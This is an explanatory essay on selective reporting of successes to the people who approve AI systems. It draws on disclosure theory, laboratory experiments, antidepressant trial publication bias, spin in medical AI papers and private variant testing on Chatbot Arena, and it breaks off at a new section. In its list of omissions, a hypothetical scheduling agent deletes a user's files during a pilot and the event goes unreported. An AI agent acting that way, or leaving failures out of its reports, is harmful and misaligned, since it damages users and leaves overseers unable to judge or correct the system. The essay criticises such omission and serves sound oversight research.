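# Selective reporting of successes in AI oversight, and how failures should be reported

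## Why a reviewer who sees only successes learns little

Selective reporting means choosing which results to report according to how favourable they are. It is an old problem in medicine and psychology. It matters in artificial intelligence because the people who decide whether an AI system goes into use, or whether its maker may alter it, often do not test the system themselves and rely on what others report. If those reports include the successes and leave out the failures, an approval can rest on evidence that a bad system would have produced almost as easily as a good one.

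An approver is the person or body that decides whether an AI system, or a change to it, goes ahead. It may be a launch committee inside the company that built the system, a hospital board that wants to buy it, or a regulator. The people who report to the approver are mostly those who did the work, such as the developer's engineers, its evaluation team or a contractor. Sometimes an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one) does the work and writes the report. A system change is any alteration to a running or planned AI system that needs approval, such as a new model version, a retrained model or a wider permission (for example, letting a coding assistant write to a live database that it could previously only read).

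Selective reporting can mislead an approver without lying. Every reported result can be true and survive an audit, yet the approver will still form a false belief if they take those results for a fair sample of all the results that exist. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, an essay from the AI research group TAIRC, argues that a report which omits a decision-changing result is incomplete even if every number in it is accurate. The approver lacks the denominator, which is the total number of tests, runs or uses behind the reported results.

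The omission can take four forms.

- Unreported tests: a team runs ten safety tests on a new model version and describes three of them in its launch memo.
- Changed measures: a company plans to judge a support chatbot by the share of complaints it resolves, finds that the share has fallen, and reports customer ratings instead.
- Discarded runs: an engineer sets a coding agent the same task five times, puts two crashes down to a faulty test machine, and reports the three runs that finished.
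- Unreported adverse events: a scheduling agent deletes a user's files during a pilot, staff restore them from a backup, and nobody mentions it in the pilot report. (An adverse event is a harmful or unwanted occurrence during a system's test or use, which counts whether or not anyone knows that the system caused it.)

Each of these can be defensible, since the test machine, for example, may really have been faulty. But an approver who is never told about the two crashes cannot judge whether that explanation holds.

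Changed measures are probably the hardest of the four to spot from outside, since the approver sees a complete set of results for the measure the evaluator kept. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments that compare people working with and without AI, lists some of the choices open to an evaluator, including model settings, prompt wording, data preparation and analysis. The choice of comparison also matters. The TAIRC essay cites a 2024 review of machine learning for equations of fluid flow, which found that 79 percent of the claims to have beaten conventional numerical methods relied on a weak baseline, meaning a poor version of the conventional method.

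### A worked example

Suppose that half of all proposed changes to a system are good and half are bad, and that the approver can tell them apart only by test results. A good change passes each test with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.6, independently of the other tests. If the approver reads a memo that describes three passes, how likely is the change to be good?

Before the reviewer sees any evidence, the change is equally likely to be good or bad. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it is good given the evidence is therefore the chance of seeing that evidence from a good change, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of seeing it from a bad one.

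Suppose the developer named three tests in advance, ran only those and reported every result. A good change passes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and a bad one with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Three passes therefore raise the probability that the change is good from 0.50 to 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.216), or about 0.77, which is decent evidence but not conclusive.

Now suppose the developer ran ten tests and picked three passes to describe. The memo can be identical, word for word, but the approver should now ask how likely the developer was to get at least three passes in ten tests. With a good change this is practically certain. A bad change gets two passes or fewer only about 1.2 percent of the time, so it yields at least three about 98.8 percent of the time. The probability that the change is good is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.988), or about 0.50. This is where the approver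 started, so the approver has learned almost nothing from three true results.

Finally, suppose the developer hands over the whole record, which contains six passes and four failures. A good change produces these results in any particular order with probability 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.00005, and a bad change does so with probability 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012. (The number of possible orders is the same in both cases and cancels out.) A bad change is therefore about 22 times more likely to produce this record, and the probability that the change is good drops to about 0.04.

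For the worst change in the pile, the same ten tests support a belief of 0.04 if the approver sees all the results, and 0.50 if the approver sees only three picked passes and knows they were picked. An approver who mistakes those passes for a fixed set of three tests will believe 0.77.

The gap is this large because a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass in this example. A pass multiplies the odds on "good" by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, while a failure multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, so it takes more than three passes to offset one failure. Leaving out the failures therefore removes the most informative part of the record, and a reader who thinks "they left out four results in ten" badly underestimates the loss. This depends on the test. If good changes pass a hard test 20 percent of the time and bad ones pass it 5 percent of the time, a pass quadruples the odds and a failure barely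 changes them. Failures matter most on easier tests, such as safety checks that any acceptable system should nearly always pass.

Selective reporting is harmful when the developer shows only a few of many results. If the approver had asked to see seven passes out of the ten, a good change would have met the demand about 99 percent of the time and a bad one about 38 percent, so a change that met it would have a 0.72 probability of being good. Seeing seven passes would give the approver most of the information that the three fixed tests gave, but only if the approver knows that the total was ten.

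Real tests are seldom independent. Ten tests of one model may all expose the same weakness or all miss it. The developer then has less to choose from, and the full record provides less evidence than ten independent results would. This changes the size of the reviewer's error but not its direction.

### Reading silence as bad news

An obvious objection is that approvers know developers want approval, so they can assume the worst about anything they do not see, and hiding a failure then gains the developer nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. It has become the benchmark result in the theory of voluntary disclosure.

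In a simple example, a developer has one test score, which is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. The developer can prove the score without effort or expense but cannot fake it. The approver knows that the score exists and credits the system with its expected score given the evidence. The developer wants as much credit as possible.

Suppose the approver first assumes that silence reveals nothing about a developer's score and credits silent developers with the overall average, 60. Developers with 80 or 100 do better by showing their scores, so they do. Only developers with 20, 40 or 60 now stay silent, and their average is 40. An approver who works this out lowers the credit for silence to 40, which gives the developer with 60 a reason to disclose. The remaining silent developers have 20 or 40, an average of 30, so the developer with 40 discloses too. Only the developer with 20 is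 still silent, and the approver can correctly infer that score, even though no law or fine compelled the others to disclose.

An approver should use this argument where its conditions hold. Disclosure must be free and credible, both sides must read the result in the same way, and the approver must know that the developer has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers nonetheless withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the business. He explained this by dropping the last condition. In his model the manager may have no information, and investors cannot tell a manager with nothing to disclose from one with something to hide.

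Suppose half of all developers have run no test and cannot prove that they haven't. Their systems are no better or worse than the rest, so they would average 60. The other half are spread evenly over the same five scores, and those with 20 and 40 keep quiet. Out of every ten developers, seven are then silent, five because they have no score and two because their scores are 20 and 40. The average for these seven is (5 × 60 + 20 + 40) / 7, or about 51, so a careful approver assumes a score of about 51 when a developer reports nothing. The developer with a 60 still gains by showing it, and the developers with 20 and 40 still gain by hiding theirs. Nobody has a reason to change course, so the unravelling stops with the two lowest scores still hidden.

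The approver's estimate of 51 is exactly right for the silent group as a whole, but it is wrong for individual developers. A system that scored 20 is credited with 51, and the developers who truly had nothing to report lose nine points because the estimate also covers those who withheld results. More suspicion would not help, since an approver who credited every silent developer with 20 would be wrong about five of the seven.

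Unlike Dye's investors, a regulator or a launch committee can refuse any change that comes without a test result. This establishes that a test exists but not how many do, and in AI development another run may take few resources. Suppose the approver of the memo with three passes thinks it equally likely that the developer fixed three tests in advance or picked three passes from ten. A good change yields such a memo with probability (0.729 + 1) / 2, about 0.86, and a bad one with probability (0.216 + 0.988) / 2, about 0.60. The approver should therefore put the probability that the change is good at 0.59. That is too low for the developer who fixed the tests in advance, whose memo warrants 0.77, and too high for the one who picked.

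### Laboratory tests of scepticism

Dye's approver is perfectly rational, but real people may not discount silence enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender holds private information and decides whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acts on the disclosure or the silence. Under unravelling, senders would disclose voluntarily, but in the experiment they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, and senders withheld bad news because they expected this. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

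The lack of scepticism in that result appeared when receivers got no repeated feedback, so people may learn to distrust silence if they are repeatedly shown what was withheld. Approvers are unlikely to learn this way, because nobody tells them after each launch meeting which test the memo left out.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, measured the same weakness and also tested senders who had many results to pick from. They recruited 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability and held balls marked A to D. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls were As and 10 percent were Ds, and in the yellow urn these proportions were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and drew 1, 3, 10 or 50 balls, then could show the receiver at most one or at most three of them, depending on which of six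 conditions the pair was in. Senders could not fake a ball. The receiver then stated how likely it was that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this guess was, whatever the urn's colour, and receivers earned more for accuracy.

The researchers scored each condition by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess, where 0 means the receiver learned nothing and 1 means the guess tracked the colour perfectly.

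| Balls the sender could show | Balls the sender drew | Correlation in theory | Correlation in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Receivers learned far less from seeing three balls out of fifty than from seeing three out of three, although every ball shown was real. Under the theory, if the number of balls shown is fixed, the receiver's information falls toward zero as the sender's supply grows.

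Receivers did notice the problem. When they saw a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average if the sender had drawn one ball, and at 0.64 if the sender had drawn fifty. But they made only about two thirds of the correction warranted by the senders' behavior. Comparing messages of equal quality, Farina and colleagues found that receivers who saw up to three balls lowered their guesses by 28 points out of 100 when the sender had fifty balls rather than three, but should have lowered them by 43. For receivers who saw one ball, the figures were 17 and 26.

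Silence and selection misled receivers to a similar degree. When the sender held a single ball and showed nothing, guesses were about 10 points too high; when the sender showed one ball picked from ten, they were about 12 points too high. But selection was more common. Senders with only one ball hid it about a third of the time, while senders with ten or fifty almost always had a good one to show. A rule that requires a developer to submit a fixed number of results would therefore do little against selection, because the developer would have submitted that many anyway. In the theory, requiring the sender to show a larger share of what exists always helps, as long as the receiver has the attention to take it all in.

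The table also shows that, in theory, a moderate amount of picking can help a receiver who knows exactly how much took place. Three balls picked from ten are more informative than three from three (0.84 against 0.69). This is because a sender with a yellow urn often cannot find three good balls among ten and has to show mediocre ones, which reveal the urn's color. The students barely benefited from this (0.62 against 0.59, not a significant difference).

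Farina and colleagues also told these receivers how many balls the sender had drawn, which approvers often don't know. They did this to isolate errors of reasoning from errors about the number of draws, and they note that receivers outside the laboratory may well not know that number. An approver can make both kinds of error. However, the receivers were undergraduates playing for about thirty dollars, not a licensing authority, and a professional reviewer who has been misled before may be warier than they were.

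In an experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes rather than one revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a report that covered only one. The receivers did not become more suspicious. Reviewers may therefore scrutinise a launch memo with full results on accuracy and none on security less than they should.

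### Why people leave failures out

Selective reporting does not require dishonest people. The laboratory senders broke no rule by showing their best balls, and they earned more by doing so. Among senders who could show three balls out of ten, the largest group played close to the most selective strategy and earned about 60 points a round. Another 9 percent, whose behaviour Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed their best balls when the urn was red but held back the flattering balls that would have misled the receiver when it was yellow. They earned about 32 points a round. Among senders who could show three balls out of fifty, 17 percent behaved like this. Because these senders' messages changed with the colour of the urn, the senders as a group revealed more than the theory predicts. A receiver who drew the right conclusions from the messages would have reached a correlation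 of 0.39, against 0.22 in theory, though the actual receivers managed only 0.15. Some people will evidently give up money to avoid misleading others with true facts, but an oversight arrangement that depended on them would be relying on a minority.

Outside the laboratory, the incentives are subtler but also favor reporting successes. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), a workshop paper on AI governance, gives four reasons why AI researchers seldom publish negative results: journals tend to reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, other researchers rarely cite them, and funders may prefer good news. Researchers who respond to these incentives can be honest in every paper and still leave the policymakers who read their work with a poor picture of what AI systems cannot do.

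There is some evidence of how much such incentives can distort a whole literature. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* cites a comparison in psychology between ordinary papers and Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the question and method, before anyone knows the result. In that comparison, 96 percent of the ordinary papers supported their hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of the Registered Reports. The gap is very large, though part of it may be due to researchers choosing Registered Reports for ideas they already doubted, rather than to missing failures. Product teams have a similar incentive to leave out failures, because a failed test can delay a launch.

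Fear of blame discourages reporting on a smaller scale. A failure report records what went wrong, the evidence for it, its cause and what was done about it, and the person best placed to write one is often the person whose work failed. Writing it exposes that person to immediate blame by name, while the benefit goes to strangers later, if anyone. The temptation to stay silent is presumably strongest after a near miss, an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so, because no customer has complained and no damage needs explaining. An engineer who restores deleted files before anyone notices can conclude, with some justification, that there is nothing to report.

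Failures can also be left out for lack of room. In the model of Farina and colleagues, the sender selects results because they can't pass on all of them, and the limit may be how much the receiver can absorb. Organisations impose such limits at every level. A tester keeps a log of every run, the team lead turns it into a two-page memo, a director turns the memo into a slide, and the approver sees the slide for five minutes. Suppose each of these three writers keeps half of the caveats and failures that reached them, which would be fairly conscientious. Only one in eight then reaches the approver, while the headline result is kept each time because it is the reason for the meeting.

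No one in that chain has hidden anything, and each person could defend their shorter version as a fair summary. But summaries tend to drop the total number of tests, and once the team lead leaves it out, the director never learns it. An approver who asks how many tests the three on the slide came from may be asking someone who doesn't know.

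## Antidepressant trials: what regulators saw and what doctors read

An approver can rarely find out what a report left out, because usually only its author has the missing results. Drug trials are a partial exception. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must give its trial results, good and bad, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve the drug. Doctors learn about the same trials mainly from medical journals, and for a long time companies could choose which results to publish there. Both records are available for a generation of antidepressants, so researchers can compare them and count the results missing from the journals.

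The FDA's record is fuller because, before a trial starts, the company registers it with the agency and files a protocol that fixes how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards the company must report the results by those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. The agency is therefore likely to catch a company that drops a failed trial or switches to a measure that came out better.

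### Matching trials to articles

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, that compared a drug with a placebo (a dummy pill). For each trial, the researchers noted the FDA's verdict on the primary outcome, the measure chosen in advance as the main test of whether the drug works. A trial was positive if the drug clearly beat the placebo on that measure and negative if it did not. The researchers called a trial questionable if it fell in between, for example if the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

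They then looked for a journal article on each trial. They searched databases and the reference lists of review articles, asked the manufacturers, and finally sent them a certified letter with a deadline. They matched articles to trials by drug, doses, number of patients, duration and lead investigator. Few articles stated which outcome was primary, so the researchers treated the comparison each article reported first as primary.

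| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journals presented 48 of 51 published trials (94 percent) as positive, while the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials in its files (51 percent) positive. Most of the gap comes from 22 questionable or negative trials that were never published. Another 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive were published as successes, and they made up nearly a quarter of the favourable articles. Nine of the 11 left out the disappointing primary result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better one. These 11 may have misled doctors more than the unpublished trials did, because even a careful reader would have counted them as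 evidence for the drug.

The articles also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues calculated each drug's effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For the 12 drugs together, the effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The journals overstated the effect of every drug, by 11 to 69 percent.

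The paper's figures also allow a rough split of this inflation. Using the FDA's numbers for only the published trials gives an effect size of 0.37. So a little over half of the inflation (from 0.31 to 0.37) came from leaving out whole trials, and the rest (from 0.37 to 0.41) came from how the articles reported the trials they covered. A rule that every trial must be published would have fixed only the omission of trials.

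All 12 drugs beat the placebo when the researchers pooled their trials, so none of this means that the FDA approved drugs that do not work. But doctors had to decide whether a modest benefit justified the side effects for a particular patient, and the published reports misled them by overstating that benefit.

The missing trials were about as large as the published ones (a median of 146 patients against 153), and well-funded companies had run them to international guidelines, so lower quality alone does not seem to explain why they went unpublished. Rejection by journals does not seem to be the main cause either. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the results or journals had turned them down, but *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) cites a follow-up of US studies in which journals had rejected only 6 of the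 124 that remained unpublished. In surveys, researchers usually said they had not submitted studies because the results were negative or because they lacked interest or time.

The count of 23 unpublished trials is probably somewhat too high. Turner and colleagues ignored articles that covered several trials at once, and some of the 23 had appeared in those articles.

### Newer drugs

In a 2022 follow-up with the same main title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files held 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and again half were positive. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, 7 (47 percent) appeared with their disappointing result stated plainly, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. (The follow-up counts 4 of 37 such trials among the older drugs, where the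 original paper has 3 of 36, or 8 percent.)

All eight of the remaining trials tested vilazodone or desvenlafaxine, the two older drugs of the four. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, five of them negative, but a doctor who looked up the drug would have found articles on only two, both positive. One negative trial of desvenlafaxine was never published. Two more were published only in a joint article, which reached a positive result because it used a different method of handling patients who dropped out.

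The inflation of the effect size also fell, from 0.10 to 0.05, which is the difference between 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation was about zero. Counting only those doses understates the inflation, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, and companies had less reason to hide those results.

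Between the approvals of the two groups of drugs, journals began to require that trials be registered, and Congress made companies post results. Both changes probably helped. But the makers of antidepressants had also faced lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity, some of it due to the 2008 paper, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially without the new rules.

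### Why harms are easier to lose

A trial usually has one primary outcome for benefit, so a reader who knows what it was can check whether the article reports it. Harms are harder to check because patients may report hundreds of different problems, nobody can list them all in advance, and many have nothing to do with the drug.

Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, reviewed research that compared published and unpublished sources. In 11 of the studies, researchers had counted adverse events in both the published and unpublished accounts of the same trials. Someone who read only the published version would have missed between 43 and 100 percent of the events, with a median of 64 percent. Other studies had checked whether documents mentioned adverse events at all, and found that a median of 46 percent of published documents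 did, compared with 95 percent of their unpublished counterparts.

Golder and colleagues also looked at 20 pooled analyses of harm and found that adding the unpublished data seldom changed the direction of the risk or its statistical significance. This may be because articles drop events from the drug and placebo groups in similar proportions, which would leave the ratio between the groups about the same even though the totals are far too low. The figures are therefore alarming, but they do not show that the published conclusions about safety were mostly wrong. Golder and colleagues also warn that researchers who find a large gap between published and unpublished data are more likely to publish it, which would inflate the 64 percent figure.

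In some cases the missing data changed the conclusion. McGauran and colleagues describe a review of one family of antidepressants in children. The published trials suggested that several of the drugs did more good than harm, but with the unpublished trials included, this held only for fluoxetine. In a lawsuit over paroxetine, another of the drugs, New York's attorney general alleged that its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had run at least five trials in children and adolescents but published only one, and that the others failed to show a benefit and suggested a possible increase in suicidal behaviour. Regulators' records can also be incomplete. McGauran and colleagues report that in 2001 Merck found a significant increase in deaths when it pooled two trials of its painkiller rofecoxib in Alzheimer's disease, and did not promptly tell the FDA.

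Articles can also omit harms by following a rule that looks neutral. Many list only the adverse events that affected more than some share of patients, often 5 percent. This excludes rare events, and the most serious harms are often rare. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 100, and ten trials each give it to 200 patients, each trial will have about two cases. An event would need to affect 11 patients to pass the 5 percent cut-off, so none of the ten articles will list liver failure. A reviewer who pools the articles will find no cases, although about 20 occurred among 2,000 patients. If equally large placebo groups had four cases between them, the full records would show a fivefold difference.

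In *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials*, Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues (2019) measured how many adverse events such rules exclude. They used clinical study reports, the long documents that manufacturers write for regulators, which appeared to list every adverse event. One trial of quetiapine, a drug for bipolar depression, recorded 316 different kinds.

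| Rule for listing an event | Kinds of event left |
|---|---|
| No cut-off | 316 |
| At least 1 percent of patients in any group | 126 |
| At least 2 percent of patients in any group | 67 |
| At least 10 percent of patients on quetiapine, and twice as common as on placebo | 5 |

Every public account of this trial that stated its rule used the last one. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had fixed such a rule before seeing the data, in this trial or the others they examined, so an author could have tried several rules and kept the one that hid an awkward event. But they don't think printing all 316 would solve the problem, because a doctor could easily miss the important ones in a list that long. They suggest deciding before the trial which harms matter most, asking every patient about those, and putting the complete list in a public registry.

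### Registration, posting and monitoring

The main remedy for missing trials is to make their existence public before anyone knows the results. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017) reports that the editors of leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial before the first patient enrols. US law allows up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The register shows the public how many trials were undertaken and what each was meant to measure.

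Registering a trial makes silence about its results easier to interpret, although it does not force anyone to disclose them. In Dye's model, managers could hide bad news because investors did not know whether the managers had any news. Once a registered trial's end date has passed, everyone knows that its sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) probably has results.

When Germany's drug assessment institute, IQWiG, assessed the antidepressant reboxetine, it knew of 16 trials with at least 4,600 patients. The manufacturer, Pfizer, refused to hand over the unpublished data, so the institute could analyse data from only about 1,600 patients. IQWiG announced that it could not judge the drug's benefit or harm from those data alone. After wide publicity, Pfizer supplied most of the missing reports, and IQWiG changed its verdict to "no benefit proven".

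Registration works less well against changes to a trial's outcome measures. Heneghan and colleagues cite a review of 27 analyses, which found that a median of 31 percent of trials published a different primary outcome from the one they had registered. Registration lets readers discover the switch, but only if they look up the register entry. When a team at Oxford checked every trial in five journals and sent a correction letter about each misreported one, the editors rejected most of the letters.

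US law also requires sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, generally within a year of the trial's primary completion date. The posting must cover the primary and secondary outcomes and the adverse events, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). The 5 percent cut-off applies here too, but only to events that are not serious. Sponsors must post every serious event, such as one that kills a patient, threatens life or leads to a hospital stay. This is a sensible compromise, since it shortens the list without hiding rare but serious harms. But the law does not cover the earliest (phase 1) drug trials or most other registered studies.

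Many sponsors do not comply. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6 percent of the trials highly likely to fall under the requirement had no results on the register. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined, so one cannot tell from the figure whether compliance is getting better or worse.

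Enforcement has been mild. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but McDermott, another law firm, counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines (*FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*). In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

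Compliance looks better for studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from the professional society RAPS, describes research from July 2026 which found that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs, and that the vast majority of the results were public. The FDA orders or agrees to each study individually, which may make a missing one easier to notice.

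Posting results a year after a trial ends comes too late to protect the patients in it. During the trial, they are protected by a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the sponsor. In many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so a doctor who hears of three heart attacks cannot tell whether all three patients were on it. The committee can see the results by group while the trial is running and can advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the United States stopped giving patients two heart-rhythm drugs after its monitoring board saw that more patients were dying on them than on placebo.

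A committee that checks the data often enough will eventually see a difference due to chance, so its plan normally requires stronger evidence at an early check than at the end. Heneghan and colleagues note that trials stopped early for benefit, after few events, can greatly overestimate how well a treatment works. The committee also depends on what the trial's staff record, and many smaller trials have no committee. The strength of a committee is that people with no stake in the drug's success see the harms first, while there is still time to act.

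### Spin in medical AI papers

Medical AI researchers show some of the same habits. At the Peer Review Congress, a conference on the quality of scientific publishing, Yuan and Tan presented *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, a study of 423 papers published in 2023 on AI tools for tasks such as diagnosis and predicting the course of a disease. They looked for spin, which they define as distorting findings so that a tool appears more beneficial than it is. One reviewer read each paper against a checklist adapted from earlier studies of spin, and a second reviewer repeated the work only where the first was unsure.

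In 56 percent of the papers, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on statistically significant results. Strong phrases such as "clearly shows" appeared in the main text of 71 percent, and 48 percent of abstracts used qualifying words that suggested more than the findings probably justified. Thirty-five percent of the papers described the AI as superior to whatever they compared it with, and 24 percent recommended using it in clinical practice without testing it in the same study on outside data, such as patients from a different hospital.

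The last figure is the most worrying, because it concerns a missing test and depends least on a reviewer's judgment of tone. The figure of 71 percent is weaker evidence, since a paper may say "clearly shows" about a result that is clear. Earlier research on spin in drug trials was more reliable because the reviewers knew that the results had been disappointing. Heneghan and colleagues cite an analysis of 72 trials with non-significant results, which found spin in 40 percent of them. Yuan and Tan had only the published papers, so they could judge how those papers presented their findings but could not count the AI tools that failed a test and never appeared in a journal. The FDA's files made it possible to count such unpublished failures for antidepressants.

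## Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many private tests

Developers test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. Its operator has a record of every score, rather like the FDA's files on antidepressants, but shares these scores only with the developer and publishes a score only if the developer releases the model. A developer can therefore test many versions and release the one that did best, without readers knowing how many others it tested.

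Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley project. Its operator, now called Arena, was formerly called LMSYS and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. By early 2025 the site had collected more than 3 million votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, remarked that people were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

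### From votes to scores

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, because a plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The method assigns each model the strength that best fits all the votes. If two models have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability a / (a + b). The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. Arena converts the strengths to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51 percent.

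Each score is an estimate, because other voters with other prompts would have produced a slightly different one. When opponents are evenly matched, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### The private tests

The main evidence on private testing comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome. In 2024 they noticed that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users less often than commercial rivals. When they asked why, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants of a model.

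The researchers assembled about 2 million votes and the leaderboard's history for 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had removed the private tests from the data it released, so between January and March 2025 they also used a script to run 5,864 battles on the site, in which they asked the anonymous models who they were. They attributed a codenamed model to a developer if it consistently named that developer. These battles should not have affected the rankings, because Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

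"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its release of the Llama 4 models, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. It reports 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. It reports none from academic laboratories on the main leaderboard.

These counts are estimates, since a model's replies can be wrong about its origin. Some of Arena's own experimental systems produced replies identifying them as ChatGPT. The researchers recognised those but may have missed other such errors. The three months they studied also coincided with Meta's launch, which probably makes Meta look more unusual than it was. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

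Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores, and the 27 variants may have been candidates for more than one Llama 4 model. So nobody outside Meta and Arena can work out how much picking the best variant raised Meta's published score, but one can calculate how much doing so could have raised it.

### How much picking inflates a score

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the highest score. Each score equals the true level plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, how far above the true level will the published score be?

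A single score lands less than 1.95 standard errors above the true level with probability 0.9744. All 27 do so with probability 0.9744²⁷, or about 0.50, so the best score has an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard errors too high. Its average is slightly higher, because the best score is occasionally far above the rest. For N variants the average, in standard errors, is

N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

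Here φ(z) is the normal density at an error of z, and Φ(z) is the probability that an error is below z. The formula adds up the ways one of the N variants can have error z while the other N − 1 fall below it. For 27 variants it gives 2.00. The published score is 20 points too high on average, even though every vote is genuine and no variant is better than another.

| Variants tested | Average inflation in standard errors | Points if the standard error is 10 | Points after 3,000 votes each |
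|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 | 16 |

Each additional variant inflates the score by less than the one before. The second variant adds about 6 points, while going from 50 variants to 100 adds less than 3. A cap on the number of variants therefore has to be very low to reduce the inflation much. Singh and colleagues suggested a cap of three at a time, which would still leave about 8 of the 20 points. They also wanted Arena to publish every variant's score.

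The usual margin of error does not account for this selection either. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. The highest score among 27 equally good variants exceeds their true level by more than that about half the time, so the interval misses the true level about 50 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

Testing the chosen variant again on new votes removes the inflation. The developer picked that variant because its errors happened to be favourable, but the errors in the new votes are independent of that choice and average zero. The operator must exclude the old votes, because pooling 1,200 of them with 1,200 new ones would leave about half of the 20-point inflation. The same remedy works for an automated research system that tries many methods and reports its best result. But second parties rarely run their own tests.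 In *Evaluation Cards*, a proposal for a standard reporting form, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs they collected had results from only one party.

### When the variants really differ

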